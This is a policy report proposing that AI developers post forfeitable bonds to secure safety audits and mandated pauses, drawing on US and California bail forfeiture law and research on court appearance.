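# Forfeitable compliance bonds for AI developers, designed on the model of US bail forfeiture

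## What a compliance bond is and which AI duties it could secure

A compliance bond is a sum of money that an AI developer posts in advance and loses if it misses a required safety audit or breaks a required pause. It is modeled on American bail, in which a criminal defendant posts money and forfeits it by failing to come to court. As of December 2026, audits and pauses appear in American AI policy mostly as voluntary pledges or as clauses in a bill that Congress has not passed.

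A hypothetical firm, Developer D, has $20 billion in yearly revenue and an outside audit of its safety practices due every 30 June. At the start of January, D deposits an illustrative $100 million with a government agency. If the auditor delivers a report by 30 June, the agency returns the deposit, and D has lost only the use of the money for half a year, worth about $2.5 million at 5% interest. If the auditor doesn't, D is in default. The agency can then declare the deposit forfeit, and D loses the money unless it has a good excuse.

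The arrangement needs at least two parties: the developer, which is bound, and the public authority to which the money will be owed. A surety may also join, which is a bank or insurer that promises to pay if the developer defaults, so that the developer need not deposit the whole sum. The bond's condition is the act or abstention it secures. Default means failing to meet that condition, with or without an excuse, while forfeiture is the formal declaration that the sum is owed. Default does not always justify forfeiture. For example, a fire at the auditor's office could put D in default without giving anyone a reason to take its $100 million.

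In the example, the condition is only that the audit takes place on time. D would get its deposit back even if the auditor reported that D had ignored half of its own safety rules, much as a defendant who attends every hearing has met the condition of bail even if the jury convicts. A drafter could also require D to pass the audit, but the return of the deposit would then depend on the auditor's judgment, and D would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

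No known law, bill or published proposal requires an AI developer to post a bond of this kind. The following description of how one would work is therefore inferred from bail, other kinds of bond and the text of the AI duties.

### How it differs from fines, insurance and catastrophe bonds

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the developers of the most capable AI models, relies on fines. A firm that skipped its audit would pay nothing until the Attorney General had brought an action, proved the violation and collected whatever penalty the court set below a ceiling. With a cash bond, the authority already holds the money, everyone knows the amount from the start, and the developer has to argue to get it back. Unlike a fine, however, a bond also burdens firms that comply, because it ties up capital (or costs a surety's fee) every year.

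Liability insurance pays out when someone is harmed. If D skips its audit and nothing bad happens, D forfeits its bond but the insurer pays nobody. If D completes every audit and obeys every order, but one of its models still causes a disaster, the insurer pays the victims up to the policy limit and D gets its bond back. Forfeited money goes to the state, so a compliance bond doesn't compensate anyone who is hurt.

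A catastrophe bond is even less like a compliance bond, despite the name. Investors buy it and collect a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster occurs, they lose some or all of their principal to the issuer. Insurers use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI version would pay the developer or its insurer after a defined AI disaster, when a compliance bond would be irrelevant. It could discipline developers only if investors demanded more interest from those they thought reckless. An AI risk bond, meaning money that a developer itself posts against damage its models may do, is closer to a compliance bond because the developer's own funds are at stake. But the trigger is still damage, which may never occur or may be too large for any deposit to cover. A missed deadline, which could trigger a compliance bond, is easier to see and comes earlier.

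### Audits that a bond could secure

Illinois has the firmest audit duty, an annual statutory audit that is about as close as AI law comes to a court date. The state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose ones) to be audited every year by an independent third party, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the bill's language. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access, record retention and the publication of results. The audit supports a wider duty to write, publish, follow and annually update a safety framework covering catastrophic risks.

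A bond on an audit also needs someone authorized to certify that the audit took place, and states have only begun to regulate who can do this. California's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A companion law, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups on standards. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to study licensing. Until such schemes are running, the bond itself would have to name acceptable auditors, or a developer could satisfy the condition with a report from almost anyone.

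On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its "four layers of controls and auditing": the companies are to adopt technical controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they stay aligned, give internal oversight staff enough power to act, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the government had announced no enforcement mechanism.

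The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is weaker. According to the White House statement reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

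Some of these pledges would work much better than others as bond conditions. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" would work because a signed contract by that date would settle whether the company had complied. A pledge to "aim to" hold a meeting would not, because a company can aim and fail without breaking its word. Even the hiring pledge would secure little, because, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could sign an engagement letter on 30 December, fulfil the pledge, and receive its first audit report in 2028.

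The FRONTIER Act would put tiered audit requirements into federal law. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each year, a large developer would have to hire a third party to audit its compliance with its own published safety framework. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

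The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Developer D's revenue is several times the threshold, so it falls in this tier if it has spent the $10 billion. It would then have to undergo continuous assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization" as well as the annual audit. The verifier would assess the quality of the framework as well as compliance, and would report at least every six months to D and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. D would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems, and 30 days to file its own report with the Under Secretary.

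Those 14-day and 30-day limits would suit a bond very well. The annual audit requirement is less suitable because it lacks a delivery date. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the developer to *retain* an auditor each year and to publish the report soon after receiving it, but doesn't say when the auditor must deliver it. The White House accord has the same gap. A bond could close it by setting its own delivery date, which is why D's duty is to have received the report by 30 June.

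The bill is a long way from enactment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a month later that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote to be held in September. Eleven AI bills did clear committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and the president as opposed to federal legislation. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

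### Three kinds of pause

A pause is a required halt to training, deployment or internal use of a model. It can come from a government order, a developer's own safety policy, or an agreement among rival developers. A bond would serve a different purpose in each case, largely because a different party decides that the pause has begun.

*Ordered by government.* Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

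The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Developer D on 1 March, based on a preliminary determination. The order takes effect at once. D has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing and does so on 2 March. The Secretary, who bears the burden of justifying the order, then has 30 days to decide and rules on 1 April. Unless a final order replaces it sooner, the provisional order lapses on 8 April, seven days after the ruling, or on 15 April (day 45) if D never asks for a hearing. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, so one issued on 7 April would run to 6 July. The Secretary may renew it on a fresh finding.

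So the 45 days are a maximum. The Secretary must also lift an order early once D meets the criteria stated in it or the danger has passed. A bond that required D to stay paused "for 45 days" would penalize it for lawfully resuming on day 38, so the bond would have to require a pause only while the order is in force. The bill's definitions of who and what must stop are more helpful, and a bond could adopt them unchanged. An order binds D's affiliates and successors and, unless it provides otherwise, covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs.

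A developer's own policy can trigger some duties. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

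The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures had not kept up. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it both leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

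The main difficulty with a bond on a company's own policy is that the company writes the condition and can rewrite it. If Anthropic had posted a bond against its 2023 policy, someone would have had to decide in February 2026 whether the new version released the money. A drafter could avoid this by tying the bond to the policy as it stood on the day of posting, though firms would then post bonds only against policies they were sure they could keep to. A second problem is that the developer usually runs the tests that trigger the pause, so its testers would have a reason to avoid finding Critical capability if that finding put $100 million at risk.

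No agreement among rival AI developers to slow frontier development is known to be in force. Some developers have called for a slower pace, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei most insistently, but the September accord commits its signatories only to controls and reviews and does not limit their speed. If the law allowed rivals to make such a pact, deposits from each party could in principle make it more credible.

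### What stands behind each duty now

As of December 2026, the sanctions attached to both audit and pause duties range from none to a prison term proposed in a bill that is not yet law.

| Duty | Standing | Sanction for breach |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit, Illinois SB 315 | State law | No figure in the Transparency Coalition account |
| Hiring an auditor, board review and other accord pledges | Voluntary | None |
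| Annual audit, FRONTIER Act | Bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Ongoing verification, FRONTIER Act | Bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Federal registration, FRONTIER Act | Bill | $10,000 per day |
| Suspension order, FRONTIER Act | Bill | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for willful breach, also a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both |
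| Pause under a developer's own policy | Company policy | None in the policy itself |
| Pause agreed among rivals | No known agreement | None |

Under the bill, Developer D would pay at most $90 million for a single violation of the audit duty that continued for 90 days, and at most $450 million for defying a provisional order for its full 45 days. Whether sums like these would deter a firm with $20 billion in revenue depends on what it gains by not complying.

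The entry for company policies needs a qualification, because a pause promised in a large developer's published safety framework already has some legal force in California. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require large developers nationwide to comply with the frameworks they publish. But developers could still amend their frameworks, and a material change would need only a public justification within 30 days.

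A bond would add most where the table has "None", and the White House accord is the obvious candidate because its signatories could post money voluntarily, without waiting for Congress. Adding a bond by law would be harder if the FRONTIER Act passed as written. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on developers in third-party auditing. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois act among the bill's targets, so an Illinois audit bond would probably be preempted along with the audit duty. Section 8 would also be the only means by which federal officials could restrict or condition a model's development or use on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which seems to rule out a bond for pauses that the Commerce Department devised on its own.

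Congress would therefore have to write the bond into the bill. The registration clause looks like the natural place, because it would already forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. Congress could add proof of a posted bond to those requirements.

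## How US bail forfeiture works, from posting to judgment

Bail lets an arrested person go home until trial in exchange for a promise to return to court. Some defendants only have to promise, while others must also put up cash, property or a guarantor. The form of bail determines what the defendant loses by missing court and what he or she loses even after appearing.

### Forms of bail

Federal judges must start with release on personal recognizance, meaning the defendant's word alone, or on an unsecured bond, meaning a promise to pay a stated sum after a default, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bail* (2017). A judge imposes stricter conditions, which can include posted security, only if a bare promise would leave too great a risk of flight or danger. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Bail* defines four kinds of secured release. With bail at $100,000, the defendant's position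 under each form is roughly as follows:

| Form | Put up at the start | Lost if the defendant attends | Lost if a forfeiture stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured bond | Nothing | Nothing | $100,000, which the court must collect |
| Full cash bond | $100,000 | Only the use of the money | The $100,000 |
| Deposit bond | Usually $10,000 | Often a small administrative charge | $100,000 in all |
| Property bond | Property worth $100,000 | Nothing | The property |
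| Commercial surety bond | A fee of about $10,000, often with collateral | The fee | The fee, and any collateral the agent needs to cover its $100,000 |

The fee in the last row, called the premium, pays for the bail agent's promise, and the agent keeps it even if prosecutors drop the case a week later. The Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *SB 562* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, puts the usual premium at 10% of the bond, though agents competing for business sometimes charge as little as 2%. The latest version of the bill would have let a judge order the agent to refund up to 80% of the premium if, for instance, the charges were dropped within 21 days. An Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 562*.

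The defendant loses the premium whether or not they come to court, so it gives them no reason to appear. The collateral does, particularly if it is a parent's house. The court receives no cash from the agent, only a written guarantee, usually backed by an insurance company, and has to collect the money after a default. Sawyer (2022) describes this arrangement in *All profit, no risk*, a report for the Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group critical of commercial bail. Developer D's $100 million deposit is the equivalent of a full cash bond, so the authority does not have to collect the money after a default.

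### The federal sequence

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 46(f), published in full by the legal research site Counsel Stack, governs bail forfeiture. If a defendant breaches a condition of the bond, for example by missing a hearing, the court *must* declare the bail forfeited. It *may* then set aside some or all of the forfeiture, on any terms it chooses, if the surety later brings the defendant into custody or if "it appears that justice does not require bail forfeiture". If the court leaves the forfeiture in place and the government asks for a default judgment, the court must enter one, which turns the forfeiture into an enforceable debt. The court may still remit some or all of the judgment on the same two grounds.

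The judge must declare the forfeiture but has wide discretion over relief from it. The rule doesn't specify a number of days for any of these steps.

By signing the bond, a surety accepts the court's jurisdiction and appoints the court clerk to receive legal papers on its behalf. The government can therefore enforce the bond against the surety by filing a motion, without starting a separate lawsuit. If the defendant does everything the bond requires, the court must release the surety and return any deposit.

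The Eighth Circuit's *Appearance Bond Surety v. United States* (1980) shows this sequence for a $100,000 bond. Stephen Ivers had pleaded guilty to running a drug enterprise, and his father Warren had signed as surety. On the morning of 1 February 1979, Ivers came to court in Minneapolis for sentencing, and his lawyer said Ivers wanted to withdraw the plea. The judge postponed the hearing until 2 p.m., but Ivers did not come back. Federal and local officers searched for four hours and arrested him at 6 p.m. in a motel where he had checked in under a false name. The next morning he pleaded guilty again and was sentenced to 13 years in prison, after which the judge declared the whole bond forfeit.

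The father objected that his son had, after all, appeared, and that the judge should have asked whether the absence was willful before declaring anything. The appeals court rejected both arguments. The bond was breached at 2 p.m. on 1 February, and an appearance on 2 February could not undo that. Nor did the trial judge have any discretion at the declaration. Willfulness, the court held, becomes relevant only when someone asks it to set aside the forfeiture or remit the judgment. (The provisions were then numbered 46(e).)

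The evidence on willfulness went against Ivers. His companion testified that Ivers had drunk half a bottle of whiskey between noon and one o'clock, but the motel clerk who checked him in at three and the officer who arrested him both said he had not seemed drunk. His father still got most of the money back. The trial judge had remitted only $75,000, citing the seriousness of the crimes, but the Eighth Circuit raised this to $99,000, mainly because the escape had cost the government so little time and trouble. In *United States v. Rock*, a court applying the much harsher law from before the Federal Rules found that it had no authority to forgive any part of a willful default.

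The order of these steps determines who has to prove what. To obtain a declaration, the government needs only a record that the court expected the defendant at 2 p.m. and he was not there. It doesn't have to show where he was or what he was thinking, which it may have no way of finding out. Whoever wants the money back has to provide the excuse and the evidence for it. In *Carolina Casualty Insurance Company v. United States*, a surety spent $2,909.52 on a fruitless search, and federal agents caught the defendant two and a half years after he absconded. Nobody showed what the capture had cost the government. The appeals court upheld the forfeiture because the trial judge had not abused his discretion by refusing relief.

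A compliance bond could follow the same order. The missed deadline alone would be enough for a declaration of forfeiture, and D would then have to prove any excuse.

### California's timetable

California gives judges much less discretion and relies much more on fixed deadlines. It also lets an excuse count earlier, because under California Penal Code section 1305 the court declares a forfeiture only if the defendant is absent "without sufficient excuse". If the judge has reason to believe there may be an excuse, under section 1305.1 the judge may postpone the case without declaring a forfeiture or issuing a warrant.

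According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. North Beach Bonding Co.* (1974), the trial court must declare the forfeiture as soon as a defendant misses court without an excuse, or the surety is released from the bond. If the court's minutes contain neither an excuse nor a reason for the absence, an appeals court will conclude that there was no excuse.

For any bond above $400, the clerk then has 30 days to mail notice of the forfeiture to the surety and a copy to the bail agent. The mailing starts the appearance period, which lasts 180 days plus five for the post. If the defendant appears in court within that period, voluntarily or in custody, the judge must cancel the forfeiture, even if the defendant hid deliberately. If the judge forgets, the surety's obligation ends anyway. Section 1306, as published by FindLaw, normally requires the court to charge for the actual cost of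 bringing the defendant back.

A surety can get relief even if the defendant does not return. The defendant's death or permanent inability to attend cancels the forfeiture if the surety proves it within the period. A temporary illness, or detention by another authority, pauses that period. In both cases the surety must not have connived in the absence. The court must also release the surety if prosecutors learn that the defendant is in custody elsewhere and decide not to seek extradition.

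Grace periods like this are common. Sawyer counted 38 states that have one, with at least six months in ten of them.

A surety that needs more time can request an extension under California Penal Code section 1305.4, with a sworn statement of good cause. The Supreme Court of California's *The People v. Financial Casualty & Surety, Inc* (2016) shows how long the process can take. Oscar Grijalva, charged with attempted murder and out on a $1.24 million bond, removed his ankle monitor at an airport and missed a hearing the next day, 23 August 2012. The clerk mailed notice on 24 August, so the surety had until 25 February 2013. It requested an extension on 20 February, and on 20 March the judge extended the deadline to 1 August.

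The surety then asked for another extension, and the judge refused. Its investigator had watched four houses and followed Grijalva's relatives into Mexico, but could report little more than that he was probably in Tijuana. The Supreme Court agreed that a judge may refuse an extension that is unlikely to produce the defendant, and that the surety has to show why it would. The court also held that extensions can run for a total of 180 days from the first order granting one, so the judge could have given Grijalva's surety until 16 September 2013, almost 13 months after the clerk mailed the notice.

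If the period ends with the forfeiture still in place, the court has 90 days to enter summary judgment for the amount of the bond plus costs. There is no further hearing, because the surety agreed to this result when it signed the bond. If the court misses the deadline, it can no longer enter judgment and the surety owes nothing. If the bail was a cash deposit, the clerk pays the money to the county treasurer after 180 days under California Penal Code section 1307, unless the court has cancelled the forfeiture.

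### "The law disfavors forfeitures"

California courts repeatedly say that the law disfavors forfeitures, so they read ambiguous bail statutes in favor of the party about to lose the money. This rule follows from the purpose of bail, which the Supreme Court of California described in Grijalva's case as bringing the accused to court, not raising revenue or punishing the surety.

The maxim has cost the state money because of procedural errors unrelated to whether the defendant returned. In *People v. National Automobile & Casualty Insurance* (Justice Johnson, 2002), an appeals court released a surety because the trial judge had not declared the forfeiture in open court. In another case, summarized by Justia, a judge entered judgment too early, while the surety's request for more time was still pending. The surety objected in a timely motion, but the trial court let the judgment stand. The appeals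 court held that letting it stand was a second error, and released the surety because the trial court had not entered a proper judgment within the 90 days.

Sureties also lose when they miss deadlines, because the maxim does not override a clear statute. In *People v. Indiana Lumbermens Mutual Ins* (Supreme Court of California, 2010), Robert Laimbeer missed a hearing in Los Angeles. A bail agent tracked him down and delivered him to the sheriff of a neighboring county 89 days later. That entitled the surety to its $35,000. But a surety has to file a motion when the arrest is in another county, because the Los Angeles court may not know about it. The surety filed only after the court had entered judgment, and the Supreme Court refused relief.

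In a Santa Barbara County Superior Court case, a bail agent missed the deadline to request an extension by one day. The appearance period on the $25,000 bond ended on 30 December 2024. The agent sent a runner to file the request that day, but the clerk's office was already shut when she got there. A guard said that only civil filings could go in the drop box, so she came back and filed the next day. Six months later, the judge refused to excuse the delay because the agent could have used the box or filed electronically. The surety then argued that the court had missed its own 90-day deadline while it was considering the request. In a tentative ruling, a second judge held that a surety could not ask for a hearing and then complain about the time it took.

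Sureties also search the clerk's paperwork for mistakes. In *County of Santa Barbara vs Lexington National Insurance Corp* (Santa Barbara County Superior Court, 2026), the surety and the bail agent swore that they never received notice of a $50,000 forfeiture. The judge tentatively ruled against them because the statute requires the clerk to mail the notice, and the court's register showed that the clerk had done so.

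In a compliance bond, every deadline the drafter imposes on the agency gives the developer a possible way to avoid forfeiture. Short deadlines would force the agency to act promptly, but a clerk's mistake could then save D $100 million.

### One missed hearing in both systems

Suppose a commercial surety has posted a $100,000 bond, and the defendant misses a hearing on Monday 2 March 2026. Nobody offers an excuse. In either system, the judge declares the bond forfeit that day and issues an arrest warrant.

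Once a federal court declares bail forfeited, the remaining steps have no fixed dates. The government can choose when to ask for a default judgment, and the surety can ask for relief before or after the court enters that judgment.

In California, the clerk must mail the notice by 1 April 2026. If the clerk mails it on 3 March, the appearance period ends on Friday 4 September. Without an extension, the court then has until early December to enter judgment. If the surety instead asks for more time on 1 September and the judge hears the request on 25 September, the judge can extend the period as far as 24 March 2027, and judgment might not follow until June. If the clerk had mailed the notice on 2 April 2026, one day late, the surety would owe nothing even if the defendant never came back.

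| Defendant returns | Federal court | California court, no extension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | May forgive all, some or none of the $100,000 | Must cancel the forfeiture; surety pays at most the cost of return |
| 1 June 2026 | Same discretion, though the longer delay counts against relief | Must cancel the forfeiture; surety pays at most the cost of return |
| 1 October 2026 | Same discretion, even after judgment | Too late; surety owes $100,000 plus costs |
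| Never | May still grant relief, but the surety has little to argue | Surety owes $100,000 plus costs |

A surety in California knows exactly how much it will save by finding the defendant on any given date, and it has as much to gain on 3 September as on 3 March. A federal surety has a reason to hurry, because delay and expense to the government weigh against relief, but it cannot know in advance how much a quick return will save. Ivers's father, whose son was gone for four hours, initially lost $25,000, but his loss was eventually reduced to $1,000.

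### What stands behind the money

A defendant who misses court risks losing money, but the most immediate risk is arrest. When Ivers failed to return at 2 p.m., the judge issued a warrant, and the police had him in custody before the end of the day. The judge may also set a higher bail for a new release. In the Santa Barbara case of the late filing, the judge responded to the missed hearing by issuing a warrant and raising bail from $25,000 to $75,000.

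Failing to appear can also be a separate crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty for failure to appear*, a person on federal release who *knowingly* misses a required court date faces up to ten years in prison if the original charge carried 15 years or more, with lower maximums for lesser charges. California also makes it a crime to willfully miss court while on bail for a felony. The prosecution therefore has to prove the defendant's state of mind, which plays no part in the federal declaration of forfeiture.

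The U.S. Code's *Surrender of an offender by a surety* lets a surety arrest the defendant, provided that it promptly delivers him or her to a United States marshal. The judge may then excuse the surety from paying all or part of the bond. The California Penal Code's *Article 6. Exoneration* (2010) also let a surety end its liability by handing over the defendant before any default. California Penal Code section 1308 bars courts from accepting new bonds from a surety that has left a forfeiture judgment unpaid for more than 30 days, unless the surety is contesting the judgment.

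Sources disagree about how much the surety's power of arrest adds. In Grijalva's case, the surety told the court that companies like it catch most defendants who abscond, at no cost to the public. Sawyer maintains that the police bring back more defendants than bail agents do, and that most people who miss a court date soon return on their own. Both were arguing for a side. Police officers found Ivers, and a bail agent found Laimbeer. Grijalva was still missing when his surety's deadline passed, despite a $100,000 reward.

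## Whether money bail makes people appear

Money bail is based on the idea that people will come to court to avoid losing money, which research supports only in part. Defendants with a commercial surety miss court less often than similar defendants released on a promise to appear, and those who do miss it are far less likely to stay missing. But when Philadelphia reduced its use of small cash bail, attendance did not measurably fall. In New York, text messages improved attendance among people who had posted no bail.

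### Flight and ordinary non-appearance

Courts and researchers tend to record every missed date as a "failure to appear", whether the defendant has left the country or mixed up the day. In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin (2018) argued that this lumps together three kinds of people. Some flee the jurisdiction, while "local absconders" stay in the area but actively and persistently avoid the court. The rest miss dates in ways that are easier to prevent and put right. Oscar Grijalva, who removed his ankle monitor and probably went to Tijuana, fled. Stephen Ivers, whom police found in a motel under a false name four hours after his hearing, was closer to a local absconder.

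The low-cost group seems to be the largest. Gouldin cites figures showing that 83% of released felony defendants attended every hearing in 2009. Most of the other 17% returned to court within a year, and only 3% of all those released were still missing after a year. The length of an absence is a rough guide to intent, since a person can hide for six months and then give up. But if most defaulters had been trying to escape justice, more of them would probably have stayed away.

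### Reminders for people who posted no bail

If many people miss court by mistake, better information should help some of them appear. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) tested this in New York City on people with summonses for minor offenses such as drinking in public. These defendants post no bail, and about 40% missed court even though doing so leads to an arrest warrant and can bring a $250 fine and up to 15 days in jail.

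The old summons form gave the court date near the bottom and mentioned the warrant only on the back. In 2016 the city moved the date and place to the top and put the warning on the front in bold. Police officers switched to the new form as they used up their old pads, so the researchers could compare people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form cut missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points from a starting rate of 47%.

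The second test covered 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. It randomly assigned them to receive no messages or three texts in the week before their hearing. Without texts, 37.9% missed court. Texts cut this by 8 percentage points on average, and by 9.9 points when the texts combined a warning about the warrant with prompts to plan the trip. Even texts that didn't mention the warrant cut it by 6 points.

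About 28% of the people who got the most effective texts still missed court, so mistakes don't explain every absence. Only 11% of defendants had given a phone number, and they were already slightly more likely than others to attend. But reminders cost very little, and these defendants had missed court in large numbers despite the threat of arrest.

### Defendants with a commercial surety

The best evidence in favor of bail comes from *The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok 2004), which used samples of felony cases from about 40 large jurisdictions between 1988 and 1996. Judges choose which kind of release each defendant gets, so a simple comparison of release types could mislead. *The Fugitive* therefore estimated each defendant's likelihood of getting each form of release from the charge, criminal record, age, sex, county and year, then compared defendants who had nearly the same likelihood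 but were released on different terms.

| Form of release | Missed court | Of those, still missing after a year | Effect of a surety bond instead: missed court | Effect of a surety bond instead: still missing after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own recognizance | 26% | 32% | 7.3 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Deposit or unsecured bond | 21% | 33% | 3.9 points lower | 15.5 points lower |
| Full cash bond | 20% | 40% | No clear difference | 25.6 points lower |
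| Commercial surety bond | 17% | 21% | | |

The first two columns of figures are raw rates, and the last two compare matched defendants. A surety bond reduced missed court dates by 28% compared with a bare promise to appear. Among defendants who missed court, it reduced the share still missing a year later by 53%.

Bail agents told researchers that 95% of their clients must show up in court for them just to break even. So they remind clients of court dates, make some of them check in regularly, and ask relatives to co-sign the bond and pledge collateral. If a client's mother has co-signed, the agent reminds her too. The application form asks for the names of employers, relatives and children's schools, which helps the agent find a client who disappears. Police departments had less time to look for people. Cincinnati alone had more than 100,000 outstanding warrants for missed court dates.

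A defendant with a surety therefore has money at stake, a supervisor and a potential pursuer, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. A full cash bond puts the defendant's money at stake without involving an agent. Defendants who posted one missed court at a rate 5.8 percentage points lower than similar defendants released on their own recognizance, which suggests that having money at stake reduces missed appearances even without an agent. But those who did miss court were the hardest to get back. Helland and Tabarrok infer that people who abandon a full cash deposit have usually decided not to return.

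The main doubt is whether the matched defendants were alike. A judge may notice things that the data leave out, and an agent can turn away a client who looks likely to run. As a check, the researchers compared how often surety and own-recognizance defendants were arrested for new crimes while awaiting trial, on the theory that unreliable people would be arrested more. The rates differed by only 0.7 points, which could have been due to chance. This is reassuring, but new arrests are an imperfect measure of who will skip court. The data are also 30 years old, from before courts could send text reminders.

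### Philadelphia's experiment with less cash bail

*Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2022) studied a policy that removed the defendant's financial stake without changing much else. On 21 February 2018, Philadelphia's new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that his office would stop requesting money bail for 25 categories of less serious offense, which made up nearly two-thirds of the city's cases. Ouss and Stevenson compared cases eligible for the policy with ineligible ones, 22,589 in all, from six months before the announcement to five months after it, so any trend that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

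Magistrates could still set bail, but in eligible cases the policy raised the share of defendants released without conditions by 11 percentage points, from 51%. The share who spent at least three nights in jail did not change, so the policy altered only the terms of release. Most of those affected would otherwise have paid a deposit of $500 or less, accepted supervision, or promised to pay if they missed court.

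Before the policy, 25% of eligible defendants missed at least one court date. The estimated effect of the policy was a fall of 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1, so a rise of more than about one point is unlikely.

That result is less decisive than it looks, because only about one defendant in nine got easier terms because of the policy. Even a large effect on those defendants would barely change the average. Ouss and Stevenson estimated the effect on them alone in two ways. The first estimate ruled out only a rise above about 9 points, so the effect could still be as large as the 7.3 points in the surety study. The second was more precise because it accounted for differences in how magistrates responded to the policy, and it ruled out a rise above about 4 points.

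A narrower test is more persuasive. For eligible offenses other than drug and property crimes, the policy cut the use of cash bail by 11 percentage points and hardly changed supervision. The researchers could rule out a rise in missed court dates of more than one or two percentage points among the people who no longer faced bail. Missed dates also did not rise among felonies alone, where the policy roughly doubled release without conditions.

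Ouss and Stevenson suggest several reasons why the money made no visible difference. Some people come to court simply because they are told to. Others are already deterred by the threat of arrest, and others miss court because of addiction, mental illness or trouble managing their time. The sums may also have been too small, but the researchers doubt this. In eligible cases with secured bail of $5,000 or less, the average was $3,750, and three-quarters of the defendants were poor enough to qualify for a public defender.

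### Illinois since the end of cash bail

Illinois went further on 18 September 2023, when its Pretrial Fairness Act abolished cash bail. The state had banned commercial sureties decades earlier, so the act ended defendants' deposits without removing any bail agents.

Early figures show little change in attendance. *A year after end of cash bail* (Hancock, 2024) reported that Loyola University Chicago researchers evaluating the act found no change in the failure-to-appear rate in the first year. The Daily Herald's *What's happened to crime rates, court-skipping since cash bail went away?* reported that the rate fell slightly overall, from 25.1%, but rose from 28.1% to 31% among people charged with felonies for which the act does not allow detention. The Loyola center's newsletter, *Front & Center #7* (Griffin, 2024), reported that warrants for missed hearings had not increased, but that the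 center was still working out whether attendance had changed.

Later evaluations have dealt more with jails than with attendance. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) found that jail populations fell in the first year but had rebounded considerably by July 2025. Supervision has also expanded. *Front & Center Newsletter #11* (Griffin, 2025) reported that the number of people in jail awaiting trial or under pretrial supervision was 17% higher than when the act took effect. Most counties had no pretrial services before a new state agency began providing them, and judges can now jail a defendant for up to 30 days for missing a required hearing. If attendance has held up, supervision and the threat of jail may have replaced deposits.

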